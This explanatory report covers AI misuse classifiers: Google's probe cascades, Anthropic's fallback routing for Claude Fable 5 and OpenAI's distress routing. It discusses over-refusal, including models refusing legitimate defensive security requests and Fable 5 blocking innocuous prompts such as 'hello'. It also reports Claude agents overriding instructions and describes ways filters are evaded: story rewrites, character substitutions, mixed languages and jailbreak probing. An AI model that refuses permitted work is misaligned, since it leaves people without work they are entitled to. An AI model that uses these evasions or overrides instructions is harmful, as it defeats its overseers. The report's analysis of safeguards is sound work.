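Four of the nine test sets measure false positives on harmless inputs: ordinary short prompts, ordinary long ones, short security questions that resemble attacks, and conversations about security that never turn malicious. The other five measure false negatives on attacks, which are short, long, spread over several turns, combined with known jailbreaks, or rewritten as stories. The researchers made the long prompts by adding code from public repositories until the prompts nearly filled Gemini's input limit. The table shows seven of the nine rates for some of the classifiers. Its last three rows show language models instructed to classify the prompt.

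| Classifier | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless short security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Story attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
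| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 15.3% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 1.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 3.7% |
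| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 2.2% |

The two averaging probes missed most long attacks. MultiMax caught nearly all of them but raised false alarms, and a MultiMax probe with twice as many heads flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts almost eliminated the attention probe's misses, and the ten-token windows did nearly as well without any long training data. This is good evidence that a probe's design can replace expensive data, at least for length. But the evidence comes from very long prompts. They average more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks have fewer than 10,000, so the tests don't show at what length in between the averaging probes begin to fail.

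The weighted error in the last column hides most of these differences. Kramár and colleagues give false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on harmless security questions and conversations a weight of 2. They chose these weights because attacks are rare and a filter should almost never interrupt ordinary users. The published totals fit an average within each of these groups, followed by a weighted average of the three. For the plain attention probe, the group averages are 0.15%, 35.9% and 6.7%:

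$$\frac{50 \times 0.15 + 5 \times 35.9 + 2 \times 6.7}{57} \approx 3.5\%$$

A probe that misses 88% of long attacks therefore scores slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Under these weights, those misses count against it no more than flagging 3.5% of ordinary long prompts would. An operator with millions of ordinary users might reasonably accept that weighting, but an attacker only has to find the kind of input the probe misses most often.

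The ranking also depends on the weights. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their main results, Flash and Pro rank ahead of every probe. Probes lead only under an earlier set of weights, which counted a missed attack one-fifth as much. Some test sets are also small. The rates for harmless multi-turn conversations, which the table leaves out, are all multiples of 1/61, so the set probably has 61 conversations, and each one changes the rate by 1.6 percentage points. The researchers trained each design 100 times and still couldn't statistically distinguish the best few. The evidence is stronger that probes came close to Flash and Pro at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

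### A cascade with two thresholds

In Anthropic's cascade, every exchange that scores above the probe's threshold goes to a second classifier. Google's version uses two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and lets the probe decide clear cases in both directions:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } z \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < z < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } z \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

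With thresholds of −1 and 3, for example, the probe alone passes a prompt with a score *z* of −5 and flags one with a score of 6. A prompt with a score of 1 goes to a language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answer is final.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start from a policy that sends every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe decide more and more of the prompts at the two ends of its score range, each time extending the end that adds the least error per language-model call saved. An operator whose budget falls between two such policies could pick one at random for each prompt. The researchers warn against this for misuse filters, because an attacker could resend a prompt until the random choice lets it through.

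A cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. The error was lowest when the probe sent Flash only a small share of the prompts, which the paper gives as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Sending Flash more than that made the results worse, presumably because the probe is right more often than Flash when the probe's score is extreme. The error bars of most of these combinations overlap, so the cost saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

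As in Anthropic's cascade, the second stage can't catch attacks that the first stage confidently passes. The averaging probe would pass long attacks because it gives them almost the same score as harmless code. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in a cascade whose early stage is a classifier that counts words and short strings of characters. They trained the classifier on jailbreaks from four public collections and tested it on five others. It confidently classified 72% of the unfamiliar attacks as harmless, so they never reached the neural network behind it.

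Their cascade sent 20% of these unfamiliar inputs to the neural network, which raised the F1 score from 0.435 to 0.573. F1 combines the share of attacks that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. If nearly all flags were correct, the share of attacks caught rose from about 28% to about 40%. Since 97% of the test prompts were attacks, a filter that flagged everything would have scored 0.985. Lowering the threshold for escalation would help little here, because the missed attacks score as low as harmless text. The first stage has to be trained on inputs like them, or use features less superficial than word counts.

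### The same attack in other words

On Google's attack sets, the miss rate also varied widely with wording, even when the aim of the request stayed the same. The selected probe missed 8.6% of the short attacks in their plain form. It missed 2.4% when the researchers applied published jailbreaks to those attacks, for example by adding a string of characters that tends to make models comply. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as part of a story, the probe missed 42.5%. Flash missed 8.6%, 8.7% and 20.7%, respectively.

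Known jailbreaks probably make a prompt look more unusual, which would help a probe, while a story makes it look more ordinary. The rewritten attacks may not correspond one-to-one with the plain requests, because an automated grader also checked that the model's answers were still harmful. Even so, a 34-point gap between plain requests and stories is a serious inconsistency, and any user can ask a chatbot to write the story. The second stage only partly fixes the problem, because Flash itself misses a fifth of these attacks.

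Changes in spelling can reverse the ranking of two filters. Majhi and colleagues altered prompts by replacing letters with digits, introducing typing errors and inserting invisible characters. Their best word-counting classifier came within one point of a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on unaltered prompts and beat it by more than 26 points on the altered ones.

A filter's score and its rank against other filters also depend on the test data. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained the same probe design on three public datasets and got F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84%. They had left the jailbreaks out of the dataset that gave 99%. They compared the other two scores with published figures for open guard models, which are safety classifiers with downloadable weights. WildGuard scored higher than the probe on the first of these two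 datasets, at 84.4%, and lower on the second, at 81.9%. Meta's Llama Guard 2 scored 71.8% and 76.8%.

### Harmless requests that resemble attacks

Similar wording also causes false positives. Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless security questions, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 6.7% of the security questions. Kramár and colleagues consider occasional errors on harmless security questions acceptable, so they give them the lowest weight in their total. Nearly all of these errors affect people who work in or study computer security.

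*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how models themselves respond to such people. The researchers, from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this American contest, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The responses came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all models from 2024.

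Claude refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%. The overall rate includes outright refusals, deflections and answers too vague to act on, although *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes all of them as outright refusals. The rate was 43.8% for requests about securing a system's configuration, 34.3% for analysing malicious software and zero for analysing logs.

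The models refused 30.5% of requests containing at least one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they consist of different requests, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the words. When the researchers tried to predict refusals from the attack words and claims of authorisation alone, they did little better than chance. A predictor that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning did much better. The models therefore seem to respond to how close a request is to harmful topics, and a defender can't prevent refusals just by avoiding a few words.

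Saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders' side) didn't help either. Models refused 21.8% of requests with such claims and 11.6% of those without. Removing the claims lowered the first rate to 13.7%. Models may have learned to refuse these requests more often because attackers make the same claims and models can't check them. Some of the drop could also be chance, since models don't always answer the same request the same way, and the researchers don't report resubmitting the requests unchanged for comparison.

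The way the study counts refusals makes all of these figures less reliable. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about malicious software can easily contain either. Of the 200 answers that people also judged, the program counted 50% as refusals and the people counted 35%. The overcount may well be greatest for the security tasks with the highest refusal rates, which would exaggerate the difference between them and log analysis.

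The study also can't show how a separate safety classifier would have treated the same requests. A model's refusal comes with no score or threshold that an operator could adjust. The models tested date from 2024 and may differ from current ones. The dataset contains no requests from attackers, so it can't show whether Llama was better than Claude at telling attackers' requests from others or simply refused less. Google's results on harmless security questions are better evidence that filters have the same problem.

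### What larger models and more examples can fix

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how much collecting more labelled examples reduces a probe's errors. They trained two probe designs on 20 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labels. The six tasks included recognising harmful requests, harmful requests inside jailbreaks and false statements.

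The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the first question is which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the second is which makes passable stage money. A probe can't separate such pairs by topic, which makes them a stricter test than most public datasets.

Wu and Wei define a probe's error as the chance that it scores a random harmless example above a random harmful one, so guessing gives 0.5. For a model with *N* billion parameters and a probe trained on *D* labels, they fit

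$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}, \qquad E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

$E(N)$ is a floor on the error that depends on the size of the model, and the fraction at the end is the share of the gap between guessing and that floor that remains after *D* labels. For false statements and the Qwen2.5 models, *A* is 0.15, α is 0.22 and *B* is 3,400. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives an error of about 0.32 for 1,000 labels, 0.14 for 10,000 and 0.097 for a million. The floor is 0.096, so labels beyond a million would barely reduce the error, whereas doubling the size of the model lowers the floor by about 14%. The measurements differ from the formula by 0.03 on average, so it is useful for planning but not for precise forecasts.

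A simple probe on the last token works better than the all-layer probe from Cunningham and colleagues when there are few labels, but the all-layer probe works better when there are many. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the all-layer probe overtook the simple one at about 9,100 labels. The formula, fitted only to smaller models, had predicted 9,300.

Probes on larger models were also less sensitive to wording. On plain harmful requests, the probe for the smallest Qwen2.5 model reached an error of 0.10. On largely the same requests inside jailbreaks, the probes for models with up to 7 billion parameters didn't reach 0.10 even with a million labels. The probe for the 14-billion-parameter model needed about 96,000 labels, and the probe for the largest model needed about 20,000. One in five of these jailbreaks encoded the request, for example by shifting every letter in the alphabet.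 A small model may be unable to decode such a request, and a probe can only use information that the model has computed.

These results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because Wu and Wei tested each probe on the same kind of data they trained it on. Google's linear probe failed because the long prompts differed from its training data, and a million more short examples would probably not have fixed that. The formula also describes models before any training as assistants, though a limited test on assistant versions of Qwen2.5 found a similar trend. Mixture-of-experts models behaved like ordinary models of a size between their active and total parameter counts, closer to the total.

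### Translation and separate thresholds

None of Google's nine test sets isolates language, and Majhi and colleagues varied the source and spelling of attacks but didn't translate them. Their results can't show whether a filter treats an English request and its translation alike. The models that filters rely on handle some languages better than others, which is a reason to expect differences but doesn't indicate how large they are.

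The results on length suggest two problems that a test of translations should look for. Translation might raise or lower all scores by a similar amount, much as additional text raises the highest score in MultiMax. A separate threshold for that language would then restore the balance between false positives and false negatives. Translation might also give harmful and harmless requests nearly the same score, as happens with long prompts under the averaging probe. No threshold could then separate them, and the filter would need training examples in that language or a more capable model. A single accuracy figure for each language wouldn't distinguish the two problems, so a tester would have to compare the underlying scores.

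Kramár and colleagues used one threshold per probe for every type of input, and chose it without using any long prompts. MultiMax missed almost no long attacks, so a higher threshold for long prompts might have removed many of its false positives. A prompt's length is easy to measure, but its language is harder to identify because a user can mix several in one prompt. An attacker could mix languages to get the most lenient threshold. Each additional threshold also needs its own test data, and Google's 812 ordinary long prompts are too few to confirm a very low false positive rate.

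## Claude Fable 5: sending flagged requests to a less capable model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Instead of refusing most of the requests that a safety classifier flags, Anthropic uses fallback, which means that an older, less capable model answers them. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected partners because of what it can do in hacking and biology.

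At launch the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. It blocked most biology and chemistry requests of any kind, because it was no longer sure that filtering only weapons questions was enough and didn't want to delay the release to build a better filter. Participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours on the cyber classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, although the British government's AI testing institute made progress towards one in a short test.

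### One request in the app and through the API

Suppose a user of the Claude app asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in a web server. The classifiers flag the message, and the app runs the same request on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model.

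Developers who use Fable 5 through the API, the interface for other companies' programs, don't get fallback by default. When a request is flagged, their program receives a response with the status code 200, which normally means success, along with a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber". A program that checks only for error codes will therefore treat an empty answer as a valid one.

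Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that developers must request fallback on every call, because it can't be turned on for a whole account or session. Retry buttons and subagents (helper processes that an AI agent starts) often build their own requests and can leave out the fallback setting. Resending a flagged request to Fable 5 doesn't help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation.

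Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens when the setting is on:

1. A classifier declines the request and reports a category.
2. The API selects the model that Anthropic recommends for that category, or the next one on the developer's own list of up to three.
3. That model receives the same request, and the developer gets one response that names the model that answered.
4. For about an hour, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model.

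If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer still gets the refusal. If a classifier intervenes partway through a streamed answer, the API keeps the text already sent and the fallback model continues from there.

Step 4, which Anthropic calls sticky routing, avoids attempts that the classifiers would probably flag again. It also makes the choice of model depend on what came earlier in the conversation. A harmless question about formatting a report goes to Fable 5 in a new conversation and to Opus 4.8 after a flagged message.

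### Why a weaker answer can be better than none

Anthropic is mainly concerned about help that Fable 5 could give beyond what people can already get elsewhere. Anyone can already use Opus 4.8, so an attacker gains little when a flagged request is sent to it. A harmless user whom the classifier flags by mistake still gets an answer, but from a less capable model.

Cheaper mistakes justify a lower threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of letting Fable 5 answer a harmful request, and *C* the cost of stepping in on a harmless one. Stepping in is worthwhile when

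$$pH > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If *H* is 99 and a harmless user loses 1 from an outright refusal, the operator should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If that user loses only 0.2 from fallback, the operator should use fallback when the chance of harm is above about 0.2%. This assumes that fallback prevents as much harm as a refusal, which is true only if the weaker model's answer adds nothing to what an attacker already has.

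The argument also assumes that a harmless user doesn't need the stronger model. A web designer asking about vitamins will hardly notice the switch, but a biologist who pays for Fable 5 because it is better at designing gene therapies loses that advantage.

### The cost in reproducibility

Someone testing a model can easily spot a refusal but may mistake a fallback answer for the stronger model's work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that outside evaluators had to search logs to find out which model had done a task. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the answer.

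The evaluation company Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its index, and it counted those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another evaluation company, published scores both with fallback and with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the overall Vals AI index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate science test that caused trouble for the 2025 classifiers, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Correct answers from Opus 4.8 must account for that difference of nearly 38 percentage points, so the classifiers flagged at least that share of the questions.

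On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. The gap isn't a reliable measure of how much fallback lowers the pass rate, since flagged tasks may be harder than the others.

Anthropic can also retune the classifiers at any time, so a tester who repeats an experiment a month later may be measuring a different mixture of models. UK AISI, the British testing institute, added a setting for fallback models to its evaluation software, Inspect, which lets testers make the choice explicit. A published score is still hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports that setting, the date and the share of tasks that went to a fallback model.

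### Hidden limits on AI development

Under another restriction at launch, Fable 5 would still answer requests about frontier LLM development instead of using fallback, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective without telling the user. Such requests include building the systems that train the most advanced language models or designing chips for them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage describing this restriction from page 13 of Fable 5's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests.

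The methods Anthropic named included altering the prompt, using *steering vectors*, which are lists of numbers added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Some press reports confused this restriction with fallback. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model for someone building their own AI, although the system card had explicitly ruled this out. An article in the same magazine a day earlier (Fortune, 2026) distinguished the two. The difference matters because users know which model answered after a fallback and can rephrase the question or go elsewhere. After a hidden intervention,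 they can't tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic weakened the answer.

Researchers objected at once. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* collects several reactions. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Others worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research.

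Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, questioned whether the restriction served its stated purpose. Anthropic had justified it by saying that recent models can speed up their own development. Howard replied that the laboratory with the best model could slow that process by not using the model for its own frontier research, while leaving it open to everyone else. His point is strong because a restriction that applies only to competitors protects the leader's position and does little to slow its work.

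Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

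Visible blocks do make probing easier, because an attacker learns after every attempt whether it worked. But secrecy also stops users from reporting mistakes, and it left outsiders no easy way to check the 0.03% estimate. Some evidence also suggests that a visible safeguard need not produce many false positives. By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier LLM development among the categories where it measured low volumes of false positives, though that may partly be because this classifier seldom fires.

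The restriction itself remained, although Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it. Anthropic told Fortune that its terms of service forbid using Claude to build competing systems. It also cited national security, giving the example of an adversary using Claude to optimise its own chips.

Suspicion has continued since the policy ended. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes a wave of claims in late November that Claude was sabotaging machine-learning work, which Anthropic denied. One developer's image model, built with Claude, still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while another built with a Gemini model produced clean ones after 4,000. Poor engineering could also explain that difference. The head of a dating company posted logs in which Claude's agents removed members' skin-tone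 preferences against instructions. He had found the problem by telling another model to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which invites a positive answer. If the logs are accurate, the agents overrode an instruction, but this is not evidence of a hidden safety layer.

### False positives, per request and per session

The day after the launch, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", which triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reported similar complaints, and an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to the outlet that the safeguards were too stringent. A summary of that report, The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, mentions a user whose only input was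 "hello!" and another who wanted help with a security architect's résumé. The summary's title is misleading because Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions covers all fallbacks.

A percentage of sessions is hard to compare with the rates per request that developers usually publish for classifiers. If each request has an independent probability *p* of triggering a flag, the chance of at least one flag in a session of *n* requests is

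$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At an illustrative rate of 0.05% per request, the chance of at least one fallback is 0.5% over 10 requests, about 2.5% over 50 and 22% over 500. A coding agent might make 500 requests in a long task. Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't give Fable 5's actual rate per request. If exactly 5% of sessions included a fallback, the rate would be about 0.5% per request for sessions of 10 requests and 0.1% for sessions of 50.

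In practice, flags cluster by subject, so they are not independent. If 4% of sessions were about biology and every one of them fell back, the average would still be below 5%, even though biologists could hardly use the model. Something close to this happened at launch, when Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Classifiers make mistakes and users can manipulate them, so Anthropic sets them to trigger well before a request becomes clearly harmful. It calls these probably harmless requests a *safety margin*, and it gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than it gave any earlier model.

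Suppose that harmful requests score 0.7 or more and that a jailbreak can lower any score by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.65, a harmful request with a score of 0.7 drops to 0.5 and gets through. With a threshold of 0.4, the system still blocks it, and the jailbreak helps only with requests that originally scored between 0.4 and 0.6, which were not harmful. But the lower threshold also gives a fallback to every honest user whose request scores between 0.4 and 0.65.

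Amazon researchers tested the margin within days of the launch. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Anthropic found in tests that Opus 4.8 and several other less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the technique had reached only the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and said this would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

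### The August biology update

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the developers rewrote the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in more detail. They asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

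Fable 5 can now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and support health professionals in more of their clinical work. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, meaning they could be used for either medicine or weapons, are still sent to a less capable model. These include requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, now answers the flagged requests.

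The size of the drop suggests that Anthropic had no lasting reason to block most of the biology requests it blocked at launch. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, but the announcement gives no miss rate before or after the change, so it's unclear whether the new filter misses more harmful requests.

Anthropic defends starting with the broad filter by comparing it with delaying the model for weeks or months. Beneficial and dangerous work can also look alike in biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. People with harmful aims can describe their work as ordinary research, and missing a single dangerous request could be catastrophic.

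This is a reasonable defence of the biology block. The improved filter came about two months after the launch, which fits the delay Anthropic describes, and in the meantime biologists still had the Opus model they would have used if Fable 5 hadn't existed. The defence is weaker for people whose requests carried no special risk, such as the security architect with a résumé or programmers whose debugging triggered the July classifier. Anthropic also had an alternative to a broad filter or a delay, since it could have opened more access for verified professionals from the start. It announced plans for such programmes at launch, but they covered few people at first.

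### Later models

Anthropic has since applied the same scheme to other models, with different rules for each subject. The table combines Anthropic's help pages for Fable 5 and 5.1 with its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5.

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier LLM development | Extracting the model's reasoning |
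|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | Opus 4.8 at launch; the API now recommends no fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked outright |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked outright |

The fallback rules depend on each model's abilities. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic judged it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry the company most. Opus 5's biology safeguards resemble those of Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract a model's reasoning are a form of distillation, and no other model answers a prompt that asks for a full chain of thought. Users can still ask Claude to explain a decision.

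Opus 5 uses a cascade that begins with a probe, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from The Batch. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and Claude's stored memory of earlier conversations. A request to summarise a folder can trigger a fallback if one document in it contains exploit code, even if the user typed nothing suspicious. Switching back to the original model may fail for the same reason until the user edits or removes the flagged text.

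Anthropic is also adding signals about how much it trusts an account, so two people who send identical text may then get answers from different models. This isn't necessarily inconsistent in the sense used here, because the same words can carry different risks from different people. But a test that compares only wording will no longer measure consistency properly.

Later versions of Fable block less. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because Anthropic changed its rules to let the September model look for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Anthropic adds in the model's system card that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

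Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If nearly all blocks are in those two subjects, these figures imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic, which sells the model, claims the safeguards are as robust as before.

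Some false positives have become more expensive for developers. In June, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that it blocked before any output. By September, it charged for such requests if they were blocked for biology, frontier LLM development or reasoning extraction, to make large-scale attempts to bypass the safeguards more expensive. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a wrongly blocked biology request of 100,000 tokens costs $1, plus the price of the fallback answer.

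### Verified access

Better text analysis won't enable a classifier to distinguish a hired tester's request for an exploit from a thief's. Stating a role in the prompt didn't help the defenders in Campbell and colleagues' study. Anthropic's verification programmes check users' roles outside the conversation and then relax the safeguards for approved users.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since 6 October 2026, covering Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. *Defense Access* is for work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply with an identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. *Red Team Access* allows users to develop exploits and carry out penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, with evidence such as professional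 accreditation or redacted test reports. *Specialized Access* is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications with the US government.

Every level forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approval for internal work doesn't cover work for clients, which needs a separate application. Approved users may still run into refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work.

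The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic describes it as a programme for organisations, without the route for individuals that exists in cybersecurity, so an independent biologist who asks a dual-use question still gets the weaker model's answer.

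## OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations and cyber requests

OpenAI has used request routers for safety in both ChatGPT and its programming service, Codex. In September 2025, ChatGPT began sending messages from people who seemed distressed to a model that OpenAI considered more careful. In February 2026, Codex began sending suspicious cybersecurity requests to a model that was worse at hacking. Anthropic introduced fallback for Fable 5 about four months later.

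### Messages from people in distress

ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in text before they answer. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon use this router for safety too. When its system detected signs of acute distress, a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking would answer, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models with deliberative alignment, the method it also used for gpt-oss. In its tests, these models followed safety guidelines more consistently than other models and were harder to manipulate.

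In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had caused GPT-4o, an older model, to flatter users and affirm destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. Many users were nevertheless attached to GPT-4o, and in late September some noticed that another model was answering part of their conversations.

In a reply reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. He said the router handled each message separately, so any switch to another model was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. He compared the routing to the existing practice of sending harder questions to reasoning models.

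The reply explained how the switch worked but not why ChatGPT didn't announce it, so users had to suspect a switch before they could ask about one. The Decoder reported that some users found the switching patronising, and that critics accused OpenAI of blurring the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. One user's analysis found that harmless emotional or personal messages, and questions about the model's own persona, often went to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". OpenAI's announcement had mentioned acute distress, but Turley referred to "sensitive and emotional topics", which would include grief over a dead pet.

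One user's tests can't show how often the router switched models needlessly. But OpenAI would likely choose a broad trigger if it considered a missed crisis much worse than an unnecessary switch. If it considered a miss 99 times as bad, the formula given for Fable 5 would put the cutoff at a 1% chance of a crisis, and about 99 of every 100 switches just above that cutoff would be needless.

### The October 2025 change and its evaluation

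In October, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the company began sending these messages instead to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast default model. This applied if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the setting that lets ChatGPT choose. OpenAI said it made the change to give helpful answers more quickly. It had updated Instant on 3 October to handle distress better.

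More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI improve how ChatGPT recognises distress, responds to it and guides people towards real-world help. OpenAI states that this work reduced responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5 Instant before and after the update.

Language models produced the published scores by grading the answers against OpenAI's policies. The table shows the share of acceptable answers in the four categories closest to the router's purpose. The last column, calculated from the scores, shows how much the share of unacceptable answers fell.

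| Test set | August version | October version | Fall in unacceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
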